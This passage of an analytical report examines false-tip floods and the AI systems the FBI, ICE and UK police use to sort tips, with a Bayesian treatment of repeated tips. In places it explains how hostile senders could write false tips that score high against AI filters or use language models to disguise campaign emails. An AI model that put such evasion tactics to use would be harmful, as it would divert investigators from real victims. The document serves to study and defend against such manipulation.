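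The researchers' later figures show that the volume of emails more than doubled between the first eight months of 2024 and the period to May 2025, but each email took less time to handle. Checking 700 emails at two hours each would occupy one person for 35 working weeks, while recognising and deleting them at ten seconds each would take about two hours in total. Even if the true times were quite different, not having to check the videos would save more time than any plausible improvement in checking each one.

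This is good evidence that recognition helped, but it comes from a few organisations describing their own experience, and none of them timed their work. Fact-checkers also have the unusual advantages of dealing with forgeries every day and belonging to networks that share warnings. EFCSN, a European network of fact-checking organisations, said that many members had identified the emails early as part of a disinformation campaign. Ilić worried about journalists elsewhere who might not realise what they were receiving. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje, in Montenegro, said that the emails had never disrupted the newsroom's overall work but that every wasted minute could have gone to something more productive. So the flood may have been less severe for these newsrooms than the word suggests.

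Filtering out messages recognised as part of a flood can also remove sincere ones. If a fake spreads widely, a sincere reader may email a newsroom with the same link and question as the operators, and a filter that deletes every message containing that link would delete the reader's too. The newsroom would lose little, since it already knows about the fake. A police tip line would lose much more, because a sincere witness might describe the same car or street as a hoaxer and add a crucial detail. Setting aside a recognised group of messages is safer if someone still reads whatever is new in them.

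The operators could also make their emails harder to recognise by using a language model to give each one a different tone, vocabulary and language at almost no cost. Fact-checkers would then have to rely on features that are harder to disguise, such as the Telegram channels the emails link to. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, identified the campaign's social media posts from similar signs, including the accounts' creation dates, stolen logos and contact with suspected bot networks. Newsrooms that sort tips with software could look for such links between messages, but only if they pool what they receive.

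Exposure has not stopped the campaign. After the first report, the operators added fake TikTok videos and magazine covers and turned to the US presidential election. They could also work quickly. A week after a US-donated F-16 crashed in Ukraine on 26 August 2024, they were emailing newsrooms a doctored picture of graffiti about the crash. They were still emailing Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, before Moldova's election in September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections*.

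In 2026 they moved on to German state and local elections. Between 30 June and 28 August, Meyer documented 141 different videos that very probably belonged to the campaign, or more than two a day. The campaign's videos falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, corruption, addiction and other things. In November, Euronews' *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026) described another round of activity. The number of public videos doesn't reliably indicate how many emails newsrooms are receiving, so these cases don't show whether fact-checkers are coping as well as they were in early 2025.

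### Reports that nobody sent to deceive

The CyberTipline is the main US hotline for reporting the sexual exploitation of children online. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs it and passes reports to the police. US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but doesn't require them to search for it. Many search anyway, using software that compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known images.

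NCMEC's hotline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, or about 99,000 a day. Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp sent more than 30 million of them. Most reports were about users outside the United States, so American police did not have to handle them all. Even so, the hotline received roughly 18 times as many reports a day as the FBI's tip line does.

In February 2026, US child-abuse investigators said they could not use many of Meta's automated reports. A report can be accurate but unusable if the software correctly matches an illegal image but the report doesn't contain enough information to identify who uploaded it. Meta must also report abuse images that people share out of outrage or as a tasteless joke, though these rarely lead police to a child in danger. The complaint is therefore partly about the law's reporting requirements and partly about how much care Meta puts into each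 report.

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024) had described the same problems two years earlier. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people for it, from platforms, police forces, NCMEC and other organisations. Officers said they received too many reports and struggled to decide which to investigate first. Two reports could look almost identical, each recording one uploaded image, yet only one would lead to a person who was abusing a child. A sorting program can't tell such reports apart if neither contains the information that distinguishes them.

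Platforms often left out helpful information. For example, the reporting form let them mark an image as a viral meme, but some did not. Interviews can't show how common each failure was, and the people who agree to them may be the ones most frustrated with the system. Interviews are still a good way to learn why officers find a report useless, which is harder to see in the official totals.

Automation also causes a legal delay. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and no Google employee had viewed them before the company reported them. A federal appeals court ruled that an officer should have obtained a warrant before opening the files. Police can usually open a file without a warrant if a company employee has viewed it first and the company's report says so. Viewing a file takes the employee a few seconds and may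 save an officer days of delay.

The REPORT Act, a US law from May 2024, gave companies more reason to report. It raised the maximum fine for a large platform's first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000, and it extended the duty to report to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Reports of enticement rose from about 187,000 in 2023 to 546,000 in 2024. Some of the rise probably reflects more crime, and some reflects the new duty. The law sets no comparable penalty for sending a useless report, so a cautious company will report doubtful cases and leave the police to sort them. The law also requires companies to keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days, which helps investigations that take a long time.

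John Richardson, a child-abuse detective in Portland, Oregon, told the television station KATU that his colleagues investigated only "probably 20%" of the online tips they received because they lacked staff, according to Hoodline's *AI-Powered Predators Swamp Portland Cops With Child-Exploitation Tips* (2026). The figure is one detective's rough estimate. Richardson also said that offenders were using AI to make abuse images from photographs on social media. An investigator may now have to work out whether the child in a picture is real before deciding how urgent the report is.

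### Changing what the sender sends

In 2024 NCMEC let companies combine reports about the same viral incident. The CyberTipline received 20.5 million reports that year, covering 29.2 million separate incidents, so combining them spared it about 8.7 million reports. NCMEC didn't have to guess which reports were true, because the company that sent the duplicates knew they were duplicates.

The number of incidents fell as well, from 36.2 million reports in 2023, but this is not necessarily good news. Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default in December 2023, which prevents it from scanning their contents. A company may send fewer reports because it describes abuse more clearly or because it detects less of it, and the totals look similar either way. Anyone pressing a company to send fewer reports should also check whether police are still finding as many children in danger.

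Hostile senders, unlike companies, respond to pressure by making their false reports harder to recognize. When researchers published the signs of Operation Overload, they also showed its operators what to change. Newsrooms can make deception harder by sharing what they receive, but they will have to keep doing it. A company can improve millions of reports with one lasting correction to its software.

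Even with better reports, police would not have enough staff to investigate every tip. Suppose half of Portland's tips were unusable and took as long to investigate as the rest. If companies stopped sending them, the same detectives could investigate 40% of the remaining tips instead of 20%, but would still have to choose which 60% to leave uninvestigated.

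## AI tip-sorting systems in use and what is known about them

Police and government agencies already use software to decide which tips people see first and, in at least one case, which ones they see at all. The FBI has scored its tips since 2019. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a language model to summarise and categorise tips in May 2025. In August 2026 the British government announced a system that redirects some calls made to 101, the police non-emergency number. These agencies have described what their systems do but published almost nothing about how well they work.

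| System | Input | Output | Role | Human step | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI lead-value score | Call synopses and text of electronic tips | Probability that a tip has lead value | Ordering | Examiners start with the highest scores | None |
| FBI social media filter | Posts directed to the FBI | The same score, compared with a threshold | Screening out | People review only posts above the threshold | None |
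| FBI call tools | Telephone calls | Transcript, summary and related threats | Grouping and summarising | Examiners work with the results | None |
| ICE tip processing | Web tips | Summary and suggested case category | Summarising and flagging | Analysts review the tip's details | None |
| UK 101 routing | The caller's reason for calling | The service that should take the call | Screening out misdirected calls | Callers can reject the result, and police take doubtful calls | Pilots in 15 forces, but no error rates |

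### The FBI's score

The FBI calls its score the "Complaint Lead Value Probability". According to the Department of Justice's 2023 inventory of AI uses, software reads the synopsis of a call or the text of an electronic tip and estimates the probability that the tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, staff refer it to a partner agency, draft an entry for Guardian or find a threat to life in it. In another version of the inventory, the department added that the highest-scoring tips come first in the queue for human review.

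The software learned from records made by people who reviewed earlier complaints, so it predicts what FBI staff would do with a tip, not whether the tip is true. If staff referred a convincing hoax to a field office, the hoax counts as a useful lead in those records. The call about the future Parkland gunman never reached agents in Florida, so if it is among the records, it counts as a tip that was not worth passing on.

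A score of this kind can still catch one examiner's lapse. Most examiners would probably refer a call about a man with guns who was planning a school shooting, so software trained on thousands of their decisions should score it highly. But the software will also repeat any mistake that most examiners make, as it would have if trained on the decisions of the detectives who believed the Yorkshire Ripper hoax.

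Some evidence suggests that FBI staff have judged tips inconsistently. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2020) audited assessments of possible homegrown extremists from October 2012 to September 2018. Associated Press' *FBI handling of terror-related tips is flawed, report finds* described weaknesses and inconsistencies across the bureau's 56 field offices. Those offices receive tips from the intake desk, so the audit does not directly measure the quality of the records behind the score. It still gives reason to doubt that agreement with past staff is a good test of accuracy.

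Bias could enter through the same records. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, who said the software seemed to raise the "classic problem" of false positives and negatives. She also wanted assurance that it did not consistently move tips about certain types of people to the front of the line. If examiners were quicker to refer vague reports that mentioned Middle Eastern men, the software could learn to do the same without anyone programming it to. The FBI could check for this by changing only the names or nationalities in a set of tips and comparing the scores.

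In a flood of false reports, the score would probably rank obvious jokes low, because staff rarely refer them. But a false tip that describes a specific threat in sober language resembles the tips that staff have referred in the past, and the closer the resemblance, the higher it should score. Ordering by score could then put a hostile sender's lies ahead of a frightened caller's muddled but true account.

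### Posts that nobody reads

The Department of Justice wrote in the 2023 inventory that the FBI also scores social media posts directed to it and, because there are so many, forwards only those above a set threshold for review. The rest are discarded based on the score alone. This practice is hard to reconcile with Jacqueline Maguire's statement in October 2024 that a human assesses every tip.

Both statements can be true if the FBI does not count a post as a tip until it enters the intake system. But someone who sees a threat online and alerts the FBI by replying to its account probably thinks they have sent a tip, and they cannot tell if their message scored too low for anyone to read. The FBI may also have changed the practice after 2023, although Maguire did not mention a change in the remarks FedScoop quotes.

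A threshold is also difficult to maintain in a flood. Suppose that 10,000 posts arrive in a day, 20 of them are real, and the filter forwards 90% of the real posts and 5% of the others. Reviewers would receive 517 posts, which five or six people could read in a day at five minutes per post. If 100,000 more false posts arrived and looked like the usual irrelevant ones, reviewers would receive about 5,500. If the sender made them as convincing as the real posts, reviewers would receive about 90,500, and the FBI would need more than 900 people to read them in a day. Staff could raise the threshold to reduce the load, but they would then lose many of the 18 real posts previously forwarded.

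These figures are invented because the FBI has not published the threshold, the number of posts it discards or the share of those posts that are real. It has good reason to keep the threshold secret, since senders could test their messages against it. Publishing the number of real posts found in a random sample of discarded posts would help senders much less.

A September 2019 email, which FedScoop obtained through a public records request, suggests that the FBI considered a larger role for the score. In it, an FBI computer specialist discussed two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything. The specialist expected more such cases once the system went live, but thought the system would spare staff "multiple reviews on junk tips".

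The email shows that the FBI knew, before relying on the score, that the score could lead staff to close tips they should have kept. The email does not prove that the FBI let software close tips unread. A redaction hides how someone had marked the two tips, and the remark about multiple reviews may mean that one person would still read each tip and the software would replace only the second or third reader. The specialist also stressed that the sample was very small. The FBI must have had some results to discuss, but it redacted much of what it gave FedScoop, including a section on "scores".

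The FBI approved a privacy assessment of its intake database in 2020, after the algorithms that decided the order of tips were already running on its servers. FedScoop found no mention of artificial intelligence in the assessment.

### Transcripts, summaries and matches

In May 2026, Patel said in *Kash Patel Uncovers Secret FBI Documents* that the tip centre had added AI tools that transcribe each call, draft a summary of the threat and search the FBI's database for related threats. He said every tip also receives a lead value, which brings the most threatening calls to the examiners' attention.

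Patel wrote that AI had "almost zero role" at the FBI when he arrived in early 2025. By then, the bureau had been using the lead-value score to sort tips for more than five years, and it had listed 19 uses of AI in 2024. The transcription, summary and matching tools may well be new.

The matching tool could help a great deal in a flood, because an examiner who sees that 400 messages share the same unusual wording can deal with them together, as fact-checkers did during Operation Overload. But Patel did not say whether the tool distinguishes repeated messages from independent reports, and an examiner could mistake the 400 messages for corroboration.

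The summaries create another risk. In 2023 the score for a telephone call depended on a synopsis typed by an examiner. If software now drafts the synopsis and the score still depends on it, an error in the draft can affect both what the examiner reads and how soon anyone reads it. If a caller mentions near the end that the man has already bought ammunition and the summary omits this, the call may get a lower score, and a supervisor who looks at the summary will see nothing wrong with the score. The examiner who took the call can correct the draft, but may not have time during a flood of tips to compare it with what the caller said.

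The only accuracy figure Patel gave was for translation, not tips. He wrote that the FBI's models translate with roughly 80% accuracy, so linguists can concentrate on the other 20%. That works only if the linguists can tell which 20% is wrong, and an average accuracy rate doesn't show them. They might have to check the whole text to find the errors. Examiners have the same problem with summaries that are usually right.

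Officials continue to emphasise speed. Deputy director Christopher Raia said AI helps the bureau identify threats and act on them faster, according to CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says* (2026). In October, Fox News' *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026) reported Patel's claim that the FBI used to need three days to move information that it now ingests and analyses immediately. The bureau then sends leads to field offices, notifies headquarters and dispatches personnel. Patel said the technology supplements people, but he did not say who checks a lead before it goes out.

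### The attacks that Patel says AI prevented

Patel credits AI triage with stopping a mass shooting at a preschool in North Carolina. He told the television host Sean Hannity that the FBI had received a tip and used AI to triage it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026).

He was probably referring to a 2025 case in Carteret County, where a 25-year-old man allegedly posted YouTube comments threatening to shoot Black children at a preschool. Google reported the comments to the FBI's tip centre on 31 August, according to court documents cited by the Department of Justice, and investigators identified the man behind the account. Local officials arrested him and released him on a $30,000 bond, and the FBI then arrested him again on federal charges, according to WORLD's *Would-be school shooter arrested in North Carolina, FBI says*.

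The case is good evidence that a tip can lead to an arrest before anyone is hurt, but weak evidence for AI triage. The tip came from a large company and concerned explicit threats to kill children, so an examiner who opened it would hardly have needed a score to see that it was urgent. Software may have brought it to the examiner sooner, but to show that this mattered, the FBI would have to publish how long the tip waited and how long it would have waited without the software. According to court documents, the alleged conduct took place on 26 and 27 August and Google reported it four or five days later, which suggests that the longest delay came before Google sent the tip.

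Patel made a similar claim about a school shooting in New York. According to the Washington Examiner, he credited a tip from private-sector partners "who are building out AI infrastructure". He did not identify the case. His wording does not make clear whether AI found the threat at the partner company, sorted the tip at the FBI, or had no role beyond being the company's business.

Even if AI did speed up the handling of both tips, two successes among some two million tips a year cannot show how often it succeeds. A system that ranked half of all serious threats too low would still produce many true success stories. Its failures would be harder to find, because a tip that nobody reaches leads to no arrest or announcement.

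### Delays after sorting

The FBI has lost time on urgent tips even after its tip centre sorted them correctly. RedState's *Inspector General Exposes FBI's Mishandling of Child Abuse Investigations in Damning Report* (2024), an article on a partisan site, quotes one such case from the Justice Department's audit of child sexual abuse tips. In May 2022 the tip centre received an anonymous complaint about sex trafficking of minors and sent it to the right field office. FBI policy also required the centre to speak to the office, but auditors found no evidence that it had. The first recorded investigative steps came about five and eight months after the complaint, and the FBI took nine months to refer the matter to the responsible state agency.

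Auditors found problems that a better score would not have fixed, because they arose in later work, including the sharing of tips between field offices and mandatory reporting to other agencies, according to Axios' *FBI still failing to properly handle child sex abuse cases, watchdog says* (2024). The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General designed the audit to follow up on its 2021 criticism of the FBI's mishandling of allegations against Larry Nassar, the gymnastics doctor. The FBI accepted all 11 new recommendations. Software that checks whether anyone has acted on an urgent tip might prevent more harm than software that moves the tip up the queue by an hour.

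Staff at the tip centre answered the call warning about the Parkland shooter but closed it without passing it to the field. Ranking tips by urgency would not have changed that decision, but a second check might have. If software had flagged that staff were about to close a call about guns and a planned school shooting, a supervisor could have reviewed it in a few minutes. The FBI has described using AI for this kind of check.

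After the shooting, the FBI invested in the tip centre's operations, training and staffing. HSToday reported that examiners were then handling about 3,100 calls and electronic tips a day. By fiscal 2025, the daily average had risen to about 5,500. The increase makes automated help more attractive, but it also leaves staff less time to notice when that help is wrong.

### ICE's summaries

ICE processes web tips with software from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The tool began operating on 2 May 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. A commercial language model writes a short summary of each tip, which the agency calls a BLUF ("bottom line up front"). It also recommends a case category from a fixed list. The department expects this to help staff find and act on tips in urgent categories faster.

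The model has had no extra training on the agency's own data. Unlike the FBI's score, it was not trained on past staff decisions, so a flood of false tips cannot corrupt its training through ICE's records. But it also was not trained on which ICE tips turned out to be useful. It sorts a tip by what the sender describes, so a false report of an urgent crime will probably go into an urgent category.

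Summaries can make false tips look more credible. Many of the callers who flooded ICE's VOICE hotline in 2017 were easy to spot because they talked about aliens from outer space. Subtler false tips might contain clues such as an odd tone, a borrowed phrase or a detail that makes no sense. A model that turns a rambling message into two clear sentences may remove those clues. It may also summarize 500 nearly identical messages in different words, hiding how similar the originals were.

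The tool writes its summaries in English whatever language the sender used, and analysts can click a button to translate the sender's description of the violation. An analyst who cannot read the original therefore depends on software for both the summary and the translation. If both contain the same mistake, the analyst may take their agreement as confirmation.

The department writes that the summary gives analysts an understanding of the tip "before they review its details". This implies that analysts still read the tips they work on. In a flood, though, they may not reach every tip, and the suggested category could determine which ones they read. The department has not published how often analysts change the category, though this would be easy to count. A very low rate could mean either that the model is accurate or that analysts accept its suggestions without much thought.

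### Britain's 101 calls

The British police non-emergency line receives 20 million calls a year, about four million of which are for other organisations, such as local councils. In the new system, an AI model matches the caller's reason to a list of likely reasons and redirects non-police matters before the caller joins the queue. The UK government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, published in August 2026, explains that the system tells callers its interpretation of their reason, which they must accept or reject. It asks further safeguarding questions when the reason falls into a broad category. If there is any doubt, the system passes the call straight to the police, and callers can always ask for a person.

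Callers can therefore correct a mistake as it happens. People who send a web tip to ICE or a post to the FBI cannot, because they never see how the software interpreted their message. An agency could offer web users the same safeguard by showing them a summary of their tip and asking whether it is right. Honest senders could then fix an omission, although hostile ones would accept any summary that helped them.

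The Home Office has tested the system for differences in accents and phrasing, and reports that pilots in 15 forces successfully diverted noise complaints, illegal dumping and minor road accidents. It has not published how many calls the pilots handled or how many they sent to the wrong place. The government says safeguards prevent anyone who needs the police from being diverted by accident, which is a very strong claim to make without those numbers. If the system diverted all four million misdirected calls and wrongly sent away one police matter for every thousand of them, it would turn away about 4,000 people a year, or 11 a day. Many would presumably notice and call back, but frightened callers might not.

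These safeguards also limit what the system can do in a flood of false reports. Prank calls are one of the problems described in the announcement, but the software can divert only callers who admit that their problem is not for the police. If thousands of people rang to report invented burglaries, the system would correctly identify each call as a police matter and put it through. Putting such calls through is the right choice for a non-emergency line, where the usual problem is confusion rather than deceit, but it means that forces should not count on the system for protection against hostile callers.

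The government is also paying for AI that transcribes 101 and emergency calls and links crime reports to identify patterns in demand. These tools resemble the FBI's more than the call-routing system does, and linking reports could help forces recognise a coordinated campaign.

### The figures that are missing

The FBI probably has, or could easily produce, much of the missing evidence. The Department of Justice recorded in 2023 that the bureau had access to the code behind its score and could test it and audit its performance. Outsiders have no results from any such tests or audits.

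Recall would be the most useful figure, but none of the agencies' disclosures includes it, either for an ordinary day or for a flood. To estimate it, an agency would have to sample the tips it discarded and, for a queue like the FBI's, also count the real tips that examiners reached too late.

A high figure from a quiet month does not show how the system would perform under attack. Suppose the FBI's score placed 95% of serious threats in the top tenth of the queue. On an average day in 2025, the top tenth would be about 550 tips, which six people could read at five minutes each. If an attacker then sent 5,000 false tips that scored higher than anything else, almost no serious threats would be among the first 550 tips, even though the software was no worse at recognising them. An agency therefore has to report how many real tips people reached in time, and the volume and type of false tips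 arriving then.

The disclosures also do not explain what the agencies would do differently in a flood. The FBI might lower its social media threshold, raise it or leave it alone. It might stop training on new records until staff had removed the false ones, or it might keep training and cause the system to score the attacker's messages as valuable leads. Managers who have not made these choices in advance will have to make them during the flood, when reviewers are busiest.

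### Rules in the United States

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. It urged agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that inhibit innovation, but it also set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that many law-enforcement uses qualify. According to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*, agencies had 365 days to document the safeguards and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

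The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, an independent review and continued monitoring. An agency that cannot see the code of a system it buys must still test it in other ways, such as by entering a planned series of queries and evaluating the answers. ICE could test its tip tool this way by submitting invented tips and checking the summaries and categories.

ICE does not have to meet the high-impact requirements for the tool because the Department of Homeland Security lists it as not high-impact. For many other uses that officials presumed to be high-impact and then exempted, the department argued that the technology only supported decisions, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the ICE tool when an analyst reads the whole tip and the summary merely saves time. If tips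 arrive faster than analysts can read them, the suggested category may determine which people ICE investigates and which victims wait, but the tool is still listed as not high-impact.

In January 2026 the FBI listed nine high-impact uses of AI already in operation, but it had not completed the required safeguards for any of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). The Department of Justice then missed the 3 April deadline and had still not posted an updated inventory in August, FedScoop reported in *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). By then the FBI had approved 139 uses of AI, compared with 50 in the January inventory.

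Public accounts of the nine uses mostly concern facial recognition and other ways of identifying people or vehicles. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* lists the FBI's summary and transcription tools as low-impact. These accounts do not make clear how the tip score is classified, so the missed deadline does not show that the FBI broke the rules on sorting tips. There is still a strong case for classifying the social media filter as high-impact, because a post below the threshold goes unread on the basis of its score alone, and that post may be a warning about a shooting.

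The systems may have been tested despite the missing paperwork. Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said that an AI review board tests each use in a variety of environments and has sent some back "to the drawing board because it's just not ready". She did not say whether the tests of the tip tools included large numbers of false tips.

The inventories are an unreliable guide to what agencies use. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that in February 2025 an inspector general found the Department of Homeland Security had initially left out 66 uses. The Department of Justice acknowledges in its *AI Inventory* that it withholds some information as sensitive to law enforcement. Some secrecy is justified, because a hostile sender could exploit a list of the words that raise a tip's score. But the department could report a system's error rates without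 revealing those words.

### Rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI by purpose, and two of the categories come close to tip sorting. One covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. The other covers systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution.

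Many tip-sorting systems would be borderline cases for both categories. A web form for information about an old murder does not take emergency calls, and a score like the FBI's estimates whether staff will find a tip useful, not whether it is reliable. A tool that rated witnesses' credibility would fit the evidence category much better. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A police force might use this exemption for software that groups tips by subject, but the exemption would be harder to justify for software that decides which tips nobody reads.

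The EU's high-risk rules would matter in a flood of false reports because they require systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to manipulate their output, including by poisoning the training data. They also require oversight by people who understand the danger of relying too much on the software. But in 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027. Police systems will also be listed in a non-public part of the EU's register, so victims and witnesses may never find out how well a tip sorter works, even if regulators do.

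Neither the American memorandum nor these two European categories would normally cover a newsroom that sorts its inbox with AI. An editor who installs such a tool can set the threshold, change it during a flood and delete the discarded tips without telling anyone. There is good reason to keep governments out of those decisions, because a state that supervised how journalists select tips could also learn who sent them. Without government supervision, the newsroom would have to check its own discarded tips, and a source who heard nothing back would not know whether a journalist had rejected the tip or never seen it.

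## What uncorroborated and repeated tips can prove

Anyone who sorts tips, with or without software, has to decide how much weight to give an uncorroborated tip and how much more to give it when other people repeat it. Probability theory gives fairly exact answers if someone can estimate how often honest people are wrong and how likely it is that all the tips come from one sender. Intelligence services and American courts have developed their own rougher answers.

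### One tip and three tips

Suppose a driver has killed a cyclist and fled, and the police know only that he owns one of the county's 1,000 white vans. Before any tips arrive, the odds that a particular owner did it are 1 to 999. A caller then names one of the owners, Harris.

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the tip is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an honest witness would name Harris with probability 0.8 when he did it and 0.04 when he did not, the ratio is 20. The odds rise to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. The tip has made Harris about twenty times as likely to be the driver, but he is still very probably innocent.

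The police can multiply the ratios of three such witnesses only if the witnesses' mistakes are independent. The combined ratio would then be 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, and the probability that Harris did it would be about 89%. The mistakes are not independent if, for example, three honest neighbours all misread the same blurred photograph in the newspaper.

*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services evaluate what people tell them, defines sources as independent if no information passes between them. By this definition, one tip can prompt another and the two can still be independent. If the police announced that a witness had come forward, later callers would still count as independent if nobody had told them what the witness said.

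Agreement also counts for more when the claim is specific. In the essay's example, two people who admit to guessing both give the same seven-digit number. The chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, so the number almost certainly came from somewhere, even though neither person is reliable. With a yes-or-no question, seven independent answers would have to agree to bring that chance below 1%. Callers who agree on a number plate therefore give much stronger evidence than callers who agree that Harris looked nervous.

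The claim may still be false even if coincidence is ruled out. The two guessers may both have remembered a local taxi firm's number, or somebody may have told them what to say.

### Why ten tips can be weaker than one

Suppose there is a small probability, q, that all the tips about Harris come from one actor who would send them whether or not he did it. For n tips that all name him, the likelihood ratio becomes:

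[(1 − q) × 0.8ⁿ + q] ÷ [(1 − q) × 0.04ⁿ + q]

The first half is the probability of receiving the tips if Harris is guilty. That could happen in two ways: the senders are honest and all n of them name him, or the actor sent every tip. The second half is the corresponding probability if he is innocent.

| Tips naming Harris | Ratio if q = 0 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 6.0 |
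| 2 | 400 | 246 | 56 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 482 | 51 | 5.6 |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | 108 | 12 | 2.0 |

If there is a 1% chance that a single actor sent all the tips, the likelihood ratio for three tips falls from 8,000 to 51, and the probability that Harris did it falls from 89% to about 5%. Under the same assumption, ten tips are weaker evidence against Harris than one tip.

The ratio falls because honest witnesses don't always identify the right person. Even if Harris is guilty, ten honest witnesses would all name him only about 11% of the time, while the actor would produce ten matching tips every time. By the third tip, the probability that honest witnesses have all made the same mistake is already far below 1%, so further tips do almost nothing more to rule that out and mainly make the actor a more likely explanation.

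Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police identity parades. They used earlier experiments to estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of parades are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then falls, reaching about 52% after thirteen. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

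Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule in ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges voted to convict. They caution that their curves for that court are unlikely to be exactly right, partly because the judges talked to one another.

The result depends on the model's assumptions that a parade is either fair or badly biased, that a bias affects every witness, and that bias is equally common for guilty and innocent suspects. Gunn and colleagues point out that if witnesses in a biased parade were still somewhat more likely to choose a guilty suspect, enough of them would eventually make the case strong again.

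With tips, the actor may be more likely to appear when the claim is false, for example because the real driver wants to frame Harris. If q is 0.01 when Harris is innocent and 0.001 when he is guilty, thirty matching tips have a ratio of about 0.2. The tips would then give the police more reason to think him innocent than they had before anyone called.

The fall is also less certain for tip lines than for identity parades. The organisers of a parade know how many witnesses looked and chose nobody, but people who saw nothing do not call a tip line. If 500 people passed the scene, ten honest calls would be no surprise, and the tenth need not weaken the case.

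The ratio would still have an upper limit of 1/q, because the actor could account for any number of tips. If q is 0.01, the limit is 100. During a flood, q could easily be 0.1 for a claim that many tips repeat, and then even a million tips could not raise the odds more than tenfold.

Investigators can therefore learn more by checking where tips come from than by collecting more of them. If a detective calls the three tipsters and is satisfied that they are separate, unconnected people, q might fall from 0.01 to 0.001. The ratio for the three tips would then rise from 51 to 482, which no number of extra tips could achieve with q at 0.01. Software that raises a claim's score each time someone repeats it would not account for whether the tips are independent.

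Checking for a single sender is not always enough, because people who have never met can tell the same lie if they want the same thing. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of Iraqi opposition members who told Western intelligence services that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Their agreement was mostly evidence of their shared interest in saying so. In a protest flood, thousands of separate people may send similar false tips, and an investigator who traced every one would find no common author.

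### Few real tips among thousands

Bayes' rule also shows why, during a flood, most of the tips an accurate filter marks as important may be worthless. The Utah State Auditor kept five of about 12,000 complaints. Suppose, generously, that all five were real. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would mark, on average, 4.75 of the five and about 120 of the other 11,995. Fewer than five of the roughly 125 marked complaints would be real, a precision of about 4%.

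If the five real complaints arrived among 100 on a quiet day, the same program would mark about six, and nearly five of those would be real. Its precision would be 83%, even though it would tell real complaints from false ones no better than in the flood. For half of the marked complaints to be real in the flood, the program would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,500.

A precision of 4% can still be useful if people read what the program marks. Reading 125 complaints at five minutes each takes about ten and a half hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 12,000. The low precision becomes dangerous when an agency acts on the mark alone, since 24 out of 25 inquiries would be unfounded. If nobody reads the rest, there is also nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one of the five will be missed.

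If false complaints became more convincing, the false-alarm rate would rise, as it would for the FBI's social media filter. Adding a second program might not help much, because two programs that read the same words could make the same mistakes. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would treat their results as if they were independent, like counting the three neighbours with the newspaper photograph as three witnesses.

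### Urgent tips and believable ones

How soon somebody reads a tip should depend on the harm a delay could do as well as the probability that the tip is true. A tip that a man will kill his wife tonight deserves attention before a tip about a bicycle stolen last week, even if the first has a 2% chance of being true and the second 90%, because the bicycle tip will be almost as useful tomorrow.

To rank tips by expected value, the reviewer multiplies the probability that a tip is true by the harm that reading it promptly could prevent, then divides by the review time. Only the harm from delay counts, so a credible tip about a thirty-year-old murder can wait if the killer is already dead.

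Suppose preventing a killing is worth 10,000 times as much as responding promptly to the theft, and both tips take five minutes to read. Before dividing by reading time, the threat tip scores 0.02 × 10,000, or 200, and the theft tip scores 0.9. Even if the threat had only one chance in 10,000 of being true, its tip would score 1 and still come first.

An attacker can exploit this scoring by claiming the gravest danger. A false report of a grave crime takes no more effort to write than one of a minor crime, but reviewers need evidence before they can safely lower its probability. If 1,000 invented murder threats arrive with one real threat that looks the same, each has about one chance in 1,000 of being true and scores about 10. Reviewers would spend 83 hours reading them before reaching a burglary report that is 90% likely to be true, because it would score only 9.

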